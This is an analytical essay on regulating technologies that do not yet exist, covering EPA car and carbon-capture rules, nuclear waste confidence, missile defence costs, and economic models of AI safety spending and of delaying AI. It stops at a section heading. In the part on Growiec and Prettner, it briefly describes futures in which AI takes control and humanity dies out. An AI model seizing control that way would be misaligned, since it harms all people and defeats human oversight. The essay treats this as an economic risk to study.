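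The judges put this burden on the EPA partly because they thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The Academy had found that a year's delay would add little pollution, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly refusing the delay could disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly refusing would cost $9 billion and wrongly granting would cost $1 billion. The EPA should then refuse only if the converter has more than a 90% chance of being ready. The court formally applied the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" and didn't calculate such a threshold, but it weighed the harm from each mistake in the same way.

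George Allen, an EPA official, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same two mistakes. If the agency kept the standard and no carmaker could meet it, the agency could relax it later. If it suspended a standard that carmakers could have met, it probably couldn't undo the mistake. The D.C. Circuit answered that relaxing the standard late would hurt whichever carmaker had done the most to comply. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and the new controls made cars slower and harder to drive. Allen was right that the agency could reverse its decision, but Ford could by then have been selling worse cars than a rival that had prepared less.

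Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the outcome but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors at all. He wanted the EPA to let outsiders challenge its method before it decided. The agency had published its technical explanation more than two months after refusing the suspension.

In April 1973 the EPA granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Carmakers fitted converters to most of their 1975 models, so the law did get the technology into use. After further postponements, the original limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, five and six years later than Congress had planned. The law is a weaker precedent for technologies that exist only as sketches, because converters were already running on test cars in 1972. Converters also depended on a change outside the car industry. Lead ruins the catalyst,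 so the EPA had to make nearly lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974.

### "Adequately demonstrated" carbon capture

Under another part of the Clean Air Act, the EPA bases its limits for power plants on the best system for reducing emissions that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Courts have let the agency extrapolate from existing plants, so the system doesn't have to be in routine use. But the EPA has to justify its choice of technology before it can impose the limit, whereas carmakers had to show that they couldn't meet a limit Congress had already set.

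Under an EPA rule issued in April 2024, coal plants that planned to run beyond 2038 and heavily used new gas plants would have to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide from 2032. In a letter from several states opposing the rule, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) argued that carbon capture "has not been adequately demonstrated yet" and that its cost was unreasonable. But the *Cheat Sheet on the EPA's Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions*, from the environmental group NRDC, says there is a robust record of carbon capture being feasible. It adds that if 90% proved too ambitious, the EPA should consider 80% or 75% instead of abolishing the standards. That is sensible, because carbon capture could still reduce emissions even if it can't remove 90% of them.

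A new administration set out to repeal the rule. In June 2025 the EPA (2025) proposed to abolish all greenhouse gas standards for fossil-fuel power plants, arguing that the plants' emissions don't contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. It also proposed a narrower alternative, which would remove the carbon-capture requirements and the guidelines for existing coal plants. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Power plant repeal* that people in the utility industry expected the agency to justify a repeal by arguing that carbon capture wasn't practical for coal plants.

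According to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, the agency's head signed a final partial repeal on 14 September 2026. If the repeal follows the narrower alternative, it removes the carbon-capture requirements. The same day, the agency also proposed repealing all its greenhouse gas regulations for power plants, and it held hearings on that proposal on 1 and 2 October. If the proposal becomes final, the state of carbon capture will no longer matter legally, because the technology will have no limit to meet.

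Requiring that a technology be "adequately demonstrated" can also hold it back. A utility has little reason to pay for one of the first expensive carbon capture plants unless a rule requires it, and the EPA can't write that rule until someone has built enough plants to show that the technology works. Governments can avoid this problem by paying for demonstrations themselves. But if the requirement were dropped, the EPA could force companies to spend billions of dollars on equipment that doesn't work.

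### Reactors and the missing repository

American utilities built most of their early nuclear reactors assuming that spent fuel would stay on site only until it was cool enough to move. It would then go to permanent disposal or to a reprocessing plant, which would extract reusable uranium and plutonium. But there was no permanent repository, and in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing indefinitely because he feared the spread of plutonium.

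The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept licensing reactors. In a 1977 notice, quoted in a ruling published on Justia, a legal database, the NRC said it would not do so without "reasonable confidence" that the waste could and would be disposed of safely. By then the storage pools were filling up. Without more storage, Vermont Yankee, a reactor in New England, would have had to close in August 1978, and the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota by spring 1979. The NRC let both plants pack their fuel more tightly in the pools, without considering what would happen if the fuel never left.

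Opponents challenged those permits before the D.C. Circuit in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). The judges told the NRC to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" of storage elsewhere by 2007–2009, when the plants' licences expired, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. But the judges left the permits in force, because cancelling them would have shut the plants down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) then refused NRDC's request to stop issuing licences while it worked out its answer.

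The NRC answered with "waste confidence" findings, which applied to every reactor, so nobody could dispute them when a particular plant applied for a licence. The prediction in these findings changed over time.

| Year | What the NRC said about a permanent repository |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Available by 2007–2009 |
| 1990 | Available by 2025 |
| 2010 | Available "when necessary" |
| 2014 | Possibly never available |

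The 1984 forecast gave exactly the years the court had asked about. Six years later the NRC moved the date back by at least 16 years. In 2010 the government withdrew its application to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a project it had worked on for some two decades, and the NRC stopped giving a date. It said instead that a repository would be ready "when necessary", a forecast that no event could have shown to be wrong.

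The D.C. Circuit threw out that forecast in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), objecting that the NRC had never examined the environmental consequences of failing to open a repository. The judges doubted that the country would overcome the political obstacles to one, but they didn't rule on how likely it was. An agency may ignore the consequences of a possible harm only if its probability is effectively zero, and "reasonable assurance" of success is far from showing that the probability of failure is that low. Suppose a repository has a 90% chance of opening in time, and failure would cause $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, which the NRC would miss if it considered only whether a 90% chance was reassuring.

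The judges found a similar gap in the NRC's claim that storage pools would be safe for another 30 years. The agency had relied on evidence that past leaks did little harm, which is a poor guide to how much harm leaks from older pools would do. It had also called fires in the pools very unlikely without considering how bad one would be.

In 2014 the NRC replaced the findings with a Continued Storage Rule, supported by an environmental study that included the case in which no repository is ever built. In that case, workers would move the fuel from the pools into steel and concrete casks within 60 years of a reactor's closure, then replace the casks every 100 years. This plan assumes that the institutions overseeing the work last forever, and the study described their collapse as a "catastrophic" but "remote" possibility.

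Opponents argued that these assumptions were unreasonable and that the NRC hadn't quantified the chance of failure. The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) upheld the rule, because federal regulations let the NRC discuss in words what it can't quantify. The judges noted that the country still had no prospective site for a repository. Under the rule, the NRC can license reactors without expecting a repository, but it has to assume that someone will look after the casks for the thousands of years that the fuel remains dangerous. The NRC has replaced a forecast about engineering and local politics with one about whether institutions will survive, and it's hard to say which is more doubtful.

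### Missile defence and the enemy's reply

Neither exhaust fumes nor spent fuel tries to defeat the technology meant to control it. Enemies do. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete, partly by means of weapons in space. On 20 February 1985, as the Office of the Historian's *22. Editorial Note* records, his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia about how the United States might move from relying on nuclear weapons to relying on defences. Nitze said that a system would have to meet two conditions:

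- It must be able to survive an attack on the system itself.
- Adding more defence must cost less than the enemy would have to spend to overcome it.

The first condition concerns safety as well as performance. Time magazine quoted Nitze's warning that vulnerable defences would be "tempting targets". In a crisis, an enemy that could destroy the satellites guiding a defence would have a reason to strike them early. The defence could then make war more likely, even if it would reduce the damage from a war that began some other way.

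The second condition compares the marginal cost of defense with that of offense. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 warheads, and a country builds 900 interceptors at $30 million each. If the system works, each interceptor stops one warhead, and only 100 get through. If the system has a 50% chance of working, the expected number that get through falls from 1,000 to 550. But if a warhead costs $10 million, the enemy can add 900 more for $9 billion, a third of the $27 billion that the interceptors cost. Then 1,000 warheads get through if the system works and 1,900 if it doesn't, an average of 1,450, which is 450 more than before the country built the interceptors.

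If interceptors cost $5 million each, the country could match every extra warhead for half its price, and the enemy would gain nothing by building more. The cost-benefit analysis should therefore include the enemy's response. The formula for expected benefit treats effectiveness as a fixed property of the technology, like the share of asteroid risk that a deflection system removes. But against an opponent who can adapt, effectiveness depends on what the opponent builds next, and may be lower when the system is needed than it was in testing.

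An enemy's reply to the programme can also be helpful. An enemy worried about an expensive race may agree to limit its missiles, which is a benefit even if the technology never works. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, his plan to link Reagan's vision to a gradual shift towards defence helped bring about the arms-control advances of 1985 to 1988. *The Strategic Concept*, the book's chapter on the plan, describes his aim as more achievable than Reagan's but no less ambitious. An advocate who relies on this benefit has to defend a forecast about negotiations, which a successful interceptor test can't confirm.

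The Strategic Defense Initiative never produced the shield Reagan had described. The Clinton administration ended it in 1993, after the government had spent about $30 billion and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Successor programs concentrated on shorter-range missiles, and later on a small ground-based system meant to stop a few long-range ones.

### The price of the Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called the Golden Dome. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term" in January 2029. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, had already published an estimate that ran to more than $500 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the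 programme, later raised the official figure to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimated that developing, deploying and running a system for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion. The official figure of $185 billion covers ten years, as The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026) notes, so the two can't be compared directly. But running costs explain little of the gap, since just over $1 trillion of the CBO's total is for acquisition.

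The two estimates may also describe different systems. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the administration had given no details of the design, so the CBO priced the capabilities listed in the president's order. Early estimates for untried technology are usually too low, but nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the difference comes from optimism and how much from a smaller plan.

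The CBO says that even at $1.2 trillion, the system would not be "an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026). It might still be worth having against a country with few missiles. Its total cost isn't enough to tell whether it would pass Nitze's second test, which compares the price of one more interceptor with that of one more missile. A $1.2 trillion system could pass where a $185 billion system failed, if the larger system were cheap to add to.

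### Burden of proof and reversibility

| Decision | Who had to show what | If the technology failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 1975 car standards | Manufacturers had to produce tests suggesting they couldn't comply; the EPA then had to show that its forecast was reliable | The EPA could relax the standards, at a cost to firms that had prepared |
| Require carbon capture | The EPA had to show that the technology was adequately demonstrated | The EPA could amend the rule, but companies would lose what they had spent |
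| License reactors | The NRC had to give reasonable assurance of disposal and, after 2012, examine the consequences of failure | Reactors could close, but their waste would remain |
| Build a missile defence | Under Nitze's conditions, supporters had to show that it would survive and be cheaper to expand than to overcome | The government could stop paying, but the enemy might keep its extra missiles |

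The burden of proof mattered less for the reactors than for the cars because the challenge came late. The court considered the car standards about 18 months before production of the 1975 models was due to start, when a change was still affordable, but by the time it considered the waste question, the reactors were already running and their pools were nearly full. Each year of operation had added waste and made stopping more expensive, so the judges could ask for better reasons but were unwilling to close the plants.

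The car standards also set a deadline, and if the converter wasn't ready by then, manufacturers had to apply publicly for relief and explain why. The NRC, by contrast, revised its own forecast when the repository wasn't ready and continued to issue licences. If licences had expired unless a repository opened by 2009, the NRC and the utilities would have had a strong reason to be honest in the 1984 forecast.

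In 1976, California instead barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of their waste, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The law keeps the state from adding to an unsolved problem, but it also gives up the electricity from reactors whose waste might have been stored safely for decades. Closing a reactor doesn't remove the waste it has already produced, so anyone who wants to avoid that risk has to decide before the reactor starts.

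## How much to spend on AI safety research

Paying for AI safety research is easier to defend than licensing a nuclear reactor before there is anywhere to put its waste, because a funder who turns out to be wrong usually loses only money. Deciding how much to pay is harder. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concluded that in most of the cases he considered, it is worth the United States spending at least 1% of its GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) annually, even if future generations count for nothing. That is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

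### Jones's model

Jones starts from the response to COVID-19, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to counter a virus that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, and uses the pandemic mainly to motivate a method. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. That figure assumes the risk is removed completely, so Jones adds a function for how far spending can reduce it.

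In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years, ten in the main case. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The probability that it does is

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)*

Here *δ₀* is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%. *N* people each spend *x*. The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove, and the second is the removable risk, which shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets the removable share, *φ* (phi), at 0.5, so even an infinite budget would leave a risk of 0.5%.

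The remaining parameter, *α*, sets how fast the removable part shrinks. It is hard to picture, so Jones derives it from *ξ* (xi), the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one entire year's GDP on safety:

*αN = −T ln(1 − ξ)*

He sets *ξ* at 0.5 as well. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

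### The results

With these values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives the following.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable (φ = 0.8) | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
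| A year's GDP removes 80% of it (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending is more effective, the best budget isn't always bigger. At *ξ* = 0.8 it is smaller than at baseline because less money achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. He drew the initial risk from 0% to 2%, *φ* from 0 to 1, *ξ* from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years, with every value in each range equally likely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

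These figures come from the March 2025 conference version. The chapter Jones published later that year keeps the conclusion about 1% of GDP, but its abstract gives the period of risk as the "next decade or two" instead of the next decade. The main results appear not to have changed, since Gilson still reported an average slightly above 8% in January 2026, with zero in about a third of simulations.

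### When the best budget is zero

The first dollar spent on safety does the most good, because the function is steepest at zero. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no dollar is. At zero spending, each extra unit of *x* lowers the risk by *αNφδ₀*. Multiplying this by the discounted value of future life, *βV*, gives the benefit. The cost is the satisfaction lost by consuming one unit less, *u′(y)*. The best budget is therefore zero if

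*αN × φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(y) < 1*

Jones simplifies this. For small values of *ξ*, *αN* is roughly *ξT*. The remaining factors give what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. A typical American has 40 years left to live but will have only 30 when the risk arrives, so Jones cuts the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 0.6 years of GDP, and the condition becomes

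*ξT × 0.6 < 1*

At baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If *φ* is five times lower, the left side falls to 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6. It also falls to 0.6 if *ξ* is five times lower, and in either case the best budget is zero.

Without the simplification, the budget reaches zero when *φ* falls to about 0.12 or *ξ* to about 0.15, yet a *ξ* of 0.20 justifies spending 7.2% of GDP, over $2 trillion a year. To use the model, an official would have to know whether spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 20% of the removable risk or only about 15%.

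### Two numbers about techniques nobody has invented

Nobody knows the values of *φ* and *ξ*. *φ* depends on every safety technique that people could develop with unlimited money, most of which don't exist yet, and *ξ* is the result of a research programme costing about $30 trillion. The closest thing to evidence is the record of AI safety research so far, on which the world was spending under $100 million a year by Shulman and Thornley's count, or about 0.0003% of American GDP. Jones presents his ranges as assumptions and cites no measurements.

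Treating every value in a range as equally likely is not a neutral way to express ignorance, because the result depends on which quantity we choose. Jones spreads the probability evenly over *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Someone who also claims to know almost nothing could instead spread it evenly over the number of years of GDP needed to halve that risk. Either number can be calculated from the other, and a *ξ* of 0.5 means one year. With the other inputs at baseline, the best budget is zero if halving the risk takes more than about 4.2 years of GDP. That has a 15% chance under Jones's even spread, but a 58% chance if every value from zero to ten years of GDP is equally likely.

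The even spread over *φ* is also a strong assumption. It implies only a 10% chance that less than a tenth of the risk is removable. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of *φ* might consider a value between 0.01 and 0.1 as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. If *φ* is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each of those ranges, the chance that it is below 0.12, the value at which spending stops, is more than half. Jones's cap on the initial risk, however, weakens the case for spending. He sets it at 2% in the main simulations, although the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

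Another problem with the 8.1% average is that Jones finds the best budget in each simulation for someone who already knows *φ* and *ξ*, then averages those budgets. A government has to choose its budget before it knows either value. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that *φ* is 0.5, and otherwise no research can help. The best budgets are 15.8% and zero, and their average, weighted by probability, is 3.2%. But a government that doesn't know which case it is in should act as if *φ* were 0.1, its average value, and the best budget is then zero.

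Learning over time would change this. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that people make decisions about AI while they are learning about its dangers, whereas the model has only one decision. In the one-in-five case, a cheap programme that revealed whether *φ* was 0.5 could be worth funding even though the full budget isn't. Lashkari also raised ambiguity aversion, which means preparing for the worst of the plausible probabilities. This could raise or lower the budget, since pessimism about the danger is a reason to spend more and pessimism about the research is a reason to spend less.

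### Ten years of costs

A simpler reason to doubt the 15.8% is that the recommended budget costs almost four times as much as its benefit is worth. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By Jones's own estimate, removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, and the programme removes two-thirds of that risk, so its benefit is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

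The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, and *x* is a share of ten years' income. But Jones enters the value of a remaining life as 180, its value in single years of consumption. In ten-year units it would be 18. He converts correctly in his introduction, where he takes the $100,000 that people would pay to avoid a 1% risk, spreads it over 10 to 20 years, and gets 5% to 10% of income a year. That is the price of removing the whole risk, so 15.8% can't be a sensible price for removing a third of it.

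With matching units, the first dollar yields about 42 cents of benefit at baseline, and the best budget is zero. The best budget becomes positive once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, the best budget is zero in about 85% of the simulations, compared with the 33.1% that Jones reports.

There is still a case for spending. In the formula, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so at baseline effectiveness Jones's results still hold for risks ten times as large. His 8.3% budget for a 0.5% risk becomes the budget for a 5% risk, and his 15.8% for a 1% risk becomes the budget for a 10% risk. Risks of 5% and 10% are the two medians from the survey of AI researchers. Someone who accepts their estimates, and Jones's guesses about *φ* and *ξ*, should still want to spend a great deal. But with these inputs a 1% risk is not enough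 to justify economically large action, contrary to what Jones told Gilson.

The problem remains with a smaller budget. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans described the result as showing that we should pay $100 billion to reduce the risk "significantly". In Jones's baseline, spending $100 billion a year for ten years reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.989%.

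Jones's baseline may be far too pessimistic. It implies that the first $1 million of AI safety research removes about one part in 90 million of the risk, whereas the 2022 study of resilient foods assumed that $1 million removes one part in 31,000. With a 1% risk and the same value of life, the first dollar yields 42 cents of benefit on Jones's assumption and about $1,200 on the 2022 study's. The gap arises partly because Jones fixes his curve by guessing what $30 trillion would achieve and assumes a smooth path down to the first dollar, while the 2022 study starts from a guess about doubling a small field. The effect of doubling a small field is much more relevant to a funder deciding on the next $10 million.

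### Willingness to pay is not the value of research

Other economists have also concluded that the world spends too little. In *The Economics of p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity), Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare futures in which AI automates all human work. In the best future, AI serves human interests and the economy grows as fast as people can add computers and robots. In others, AI takes control and humans die out, either at once or after a period of prosperity. Growiec and Prettner ask how much of this risk a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much they would pay to avoid it.

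Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even if that risk were low, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The planner accepts the risk only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, because enormous wealth can then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even in that case, the planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that there is an "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety and alignment research.

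The conclusion that too little is spent on AI safety research needs another premise, because removing a risk with certainty is worth more than research that may fail. Suppose the planner would give up 10% of consumption every year to be certain of removing a 1% risk. A research programme with a one-in-five chance of halving that risk removes a tenth of the risk on average, so it is worth roughly 1% of consumption. If its chance of success is one in 100, it is worth about 0.05%. To show underinvestment, Growiec and Prettner would have to compare the cost of the next research project with the reduction in risk it is likely to bring.

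Their own account of alignment makes this harder. They argue that training can produce goals its designers didn't intend, that people can't state exactly what they value, and that researchers have to succeed on the first critical try. These are reasons to think both that AI is dangerous and that research may fail to make it safe. In Jones's terms, they raise *δ₀* and lower *φ*. The best budget in his formula depends only on the product of the two, so doubling the danger and halving the removable share leaves it unchanged. Someone who becomes more worried about AI because alignment looks harder therefore shouldn't automatically want to spend more on alignment research. The extra worry might be a better reason to avoid building the system.

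### What governments pay to avoid extinction

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more, but asks whether governments have ever valued avoiding extinction the way he does. She tests this with asteroid defence, putting the cost of American efforts since 2015 at $3 billion, a figure she considers generous. She guesses that these efforts halved the risk of an impact that would devastate all or much of the United States. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, so the government behaved as if each were worth about $0.75 million, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million.

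The guess that the risk has halved is probably too favourable. Nearly 60% of the risk in Chevalier's calculation comes from asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and the DART test provides little evidence about whether we could deflect those. If the money halved only the risk from smaller asteroids, the implied value per life is about $1.8 million, still less than a quarter of Jones's figure.

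Low spending on asteroid defence is a reason to doubt that a government would adopt Jones's budget just because its own value of a statistical life implies it. But it doesn't show that low spending is right. People may find it hard to judge tiny probabilities, as Chevalier suggests, and in a 2023 survey 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Chevalier also notes that the technology for asteroid defence is much better, and better defined, than anything available for AI.

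Asteroid defence protects every country, including those that don't pay for it, and so would alignment research that anyone can use. If the United States paid for the research, other countries could avoid paying for their own. They could also respond to American limits on AI by developing it faster themselves, which would undo some of the benefit of those limits.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers do too little safety research because they pay for it upfront while their competitors share in the results. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) Suppose a project costs $2 billion and is worth $10 billion to society, but the company that pays for it captures only a tenth of the benefit. The company would lose $1 billion, so it won't start the project. This is a good argument for public funding. It doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe,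 but it does assume that the research is worth $10 billion.

### Spending now and after a sudden increase

People agree that present spending is tiny compared with Jones's budgets, but estimates of it are rough. Shulman and Thornley's upper limit of $100 million a year is ten times the figure in the resilient-foods study. A post that summarises Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, and has the same title, says the world spends "close to zero dollars". Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Any total depends on what counts as safety research, particularly inside AI companies, where the same engineers may work both on making a system obey its users and on making it commercially successful.

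The evidence on what more money would achieve is much weaker than the case that the stakes are high. Jones's *ξ* is a guess, like the earlier figures for doubling the field. He ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective, and suggests slowing down, safety research and a focus on narrow uses such as medicine as possibilities. His $100 billion therefore has no list of projects attached, unlike the package that Shulman and Thornley priced. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post, argues that spending should rise more than a thousandfold. A commenter on it also asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and would be "very concerned" about a sudden $100 billion a year, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

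A fast increase in spending would first run into a shortage of people. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on AI safety at a cost of $500,000 each, and their funders double the budget to $1 billion. If only 200 more people can do the work this year, competition for staff could push the cost to about $833,000 each. The extra $500 million would add only 200 researchers, at $2.5 million each, five times the original price. At $500,000 each, Jones's $100 billion would pay for 200,000 researchers, but the 2022 study's forecast was only 500 by the time dangerous systems exist. Spending on computing time avoids some of this shortage, but someone still has to design the experiments and understand the results.

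Some of the money would also make AI more capable. Training a model on human judgements of its answers reduces unwanted output, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. In Jones's function, spending can only lower the risk. But suppose a programme removes 2% of the risk directly and adds 1% by helping companies deploy stronger systems sooner. Its net effect is half what its supporters claim. If the research then turns out half as good as they hoped and the side effect stays the same, the programme doesn't reduce the risk at all. Lashkari argued that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. He put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's minimum for safety spending would have matched it. Jones's idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research would at least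 make development more expensive.

The budget could still grow a lot over several years. Higher pay attracts students and engineers from other fields, and a funder who raises the budget in steps can check whether the new teams produce anything before hiring more. But new researchers take time to train. If training takes three years and dangerous systems are four years away, someone hired today can contribute for one year before those systems arrive, while someone hired two years from now won't be ready in time.

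## How long to delay AI while safety research catches up

If new researchers can't finish their training before dangerous AI systems arrive, another option is to delay the systems. The extra time is worth whatever safety research achieves during it, minus what people lose by waiting. Nobody has done that research yet, so an argument for a delay of three years, or ten, relies on a forecast of its results.

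### A minimal model

A very simplified model shows how much depends on that forecast. Suppose a developer could launch a powerful AI system today with a probability *r₀* of catastrophe, and safety research lowers this risk at a constant proportional rate *k*. After *t* years the risk is *r₀e^(−kt)*. Waiting costs *m* a year, measured as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy. The total expected loss is then

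*r₀e^(−kt) + mt*

Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk at a rate of *kr₀e^(−kt)* a year and costs *m* a year. The best time to launch is when these are equal, so the best delay is

*ln(kr₀ ÷ m) ÷ k*

If *kr₀* is no larger than *m*, research lowers the risk too slowly to justify any delay. The results below assume an initial risk of 20% and a waiting cost of 1% a year.

| *k* | Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Total expected loss |
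|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | None | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.9 years | 10% | 16.9% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6 years | 2% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 years | 1% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 99% | 11 months | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Doubling *k* from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the best delay from zero to almost seven years, and nobody has measured *k* well enough to tell those two values apart. People who agree on a delay can also expect very different risks at the end of it. The best delay is 4.8 years if *k* is 0.07, which is close to the best delay if *k* is 0.5, but the risk at launch is 14% with the lower value and 2% with the higher one.

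Waiting can still make sense when *k* is uncertain. A delay of 4.6 years gives an expected loss of 20.5% if *k* turns out to be 0.05 and 6.6% if it turns out to be 0.5, compared with 20% in either case for launching immediately. If the two values are equally likely, the best fixed delay is about 4.3 years. A developer who can tell after a year or two whether the research is working does better still, because they can stop waiting if it isn't.

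This result depends on waiting causing only small losses and on safety research continuing throughout. A pause that also kept safety researchers from working with the most advanced systems could reduce *k*, and the developer would then bear the losses from the delay and gain little in return.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a fuller calculation of the same kind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Bostrom expects that such a system would cure diseases and reverse ageing if it did what people wanted, so the main harm of waiting is that people die before they can benefit. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

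Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have an average of about 40 years left. He assumes that with it they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

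When people can also choose to wait, Bostrom assumes, like the minimal model, that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. In the notation used above, his best delay is

*ln[r₀(m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ k*

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, 2.5%, and *m₁* is the rate after a successful one, about 0.07%. The formula gives these delays:

| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
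|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because fast research finishes most of the work early and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. Bostrom chooses rates that cover a wide range and says some may be unrealistically extreme. He offers no evidence about which rate is realistic.

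The constant death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it spreads deaths evenly, whereas most people alive today will survive the next decade. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in the formula, an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The correct delay is somewhat shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

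Other changes matter less. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year extends the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch is also much better than life now, the best delay gets shorter again. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it too, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

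### Why Bostrom favours a late pause

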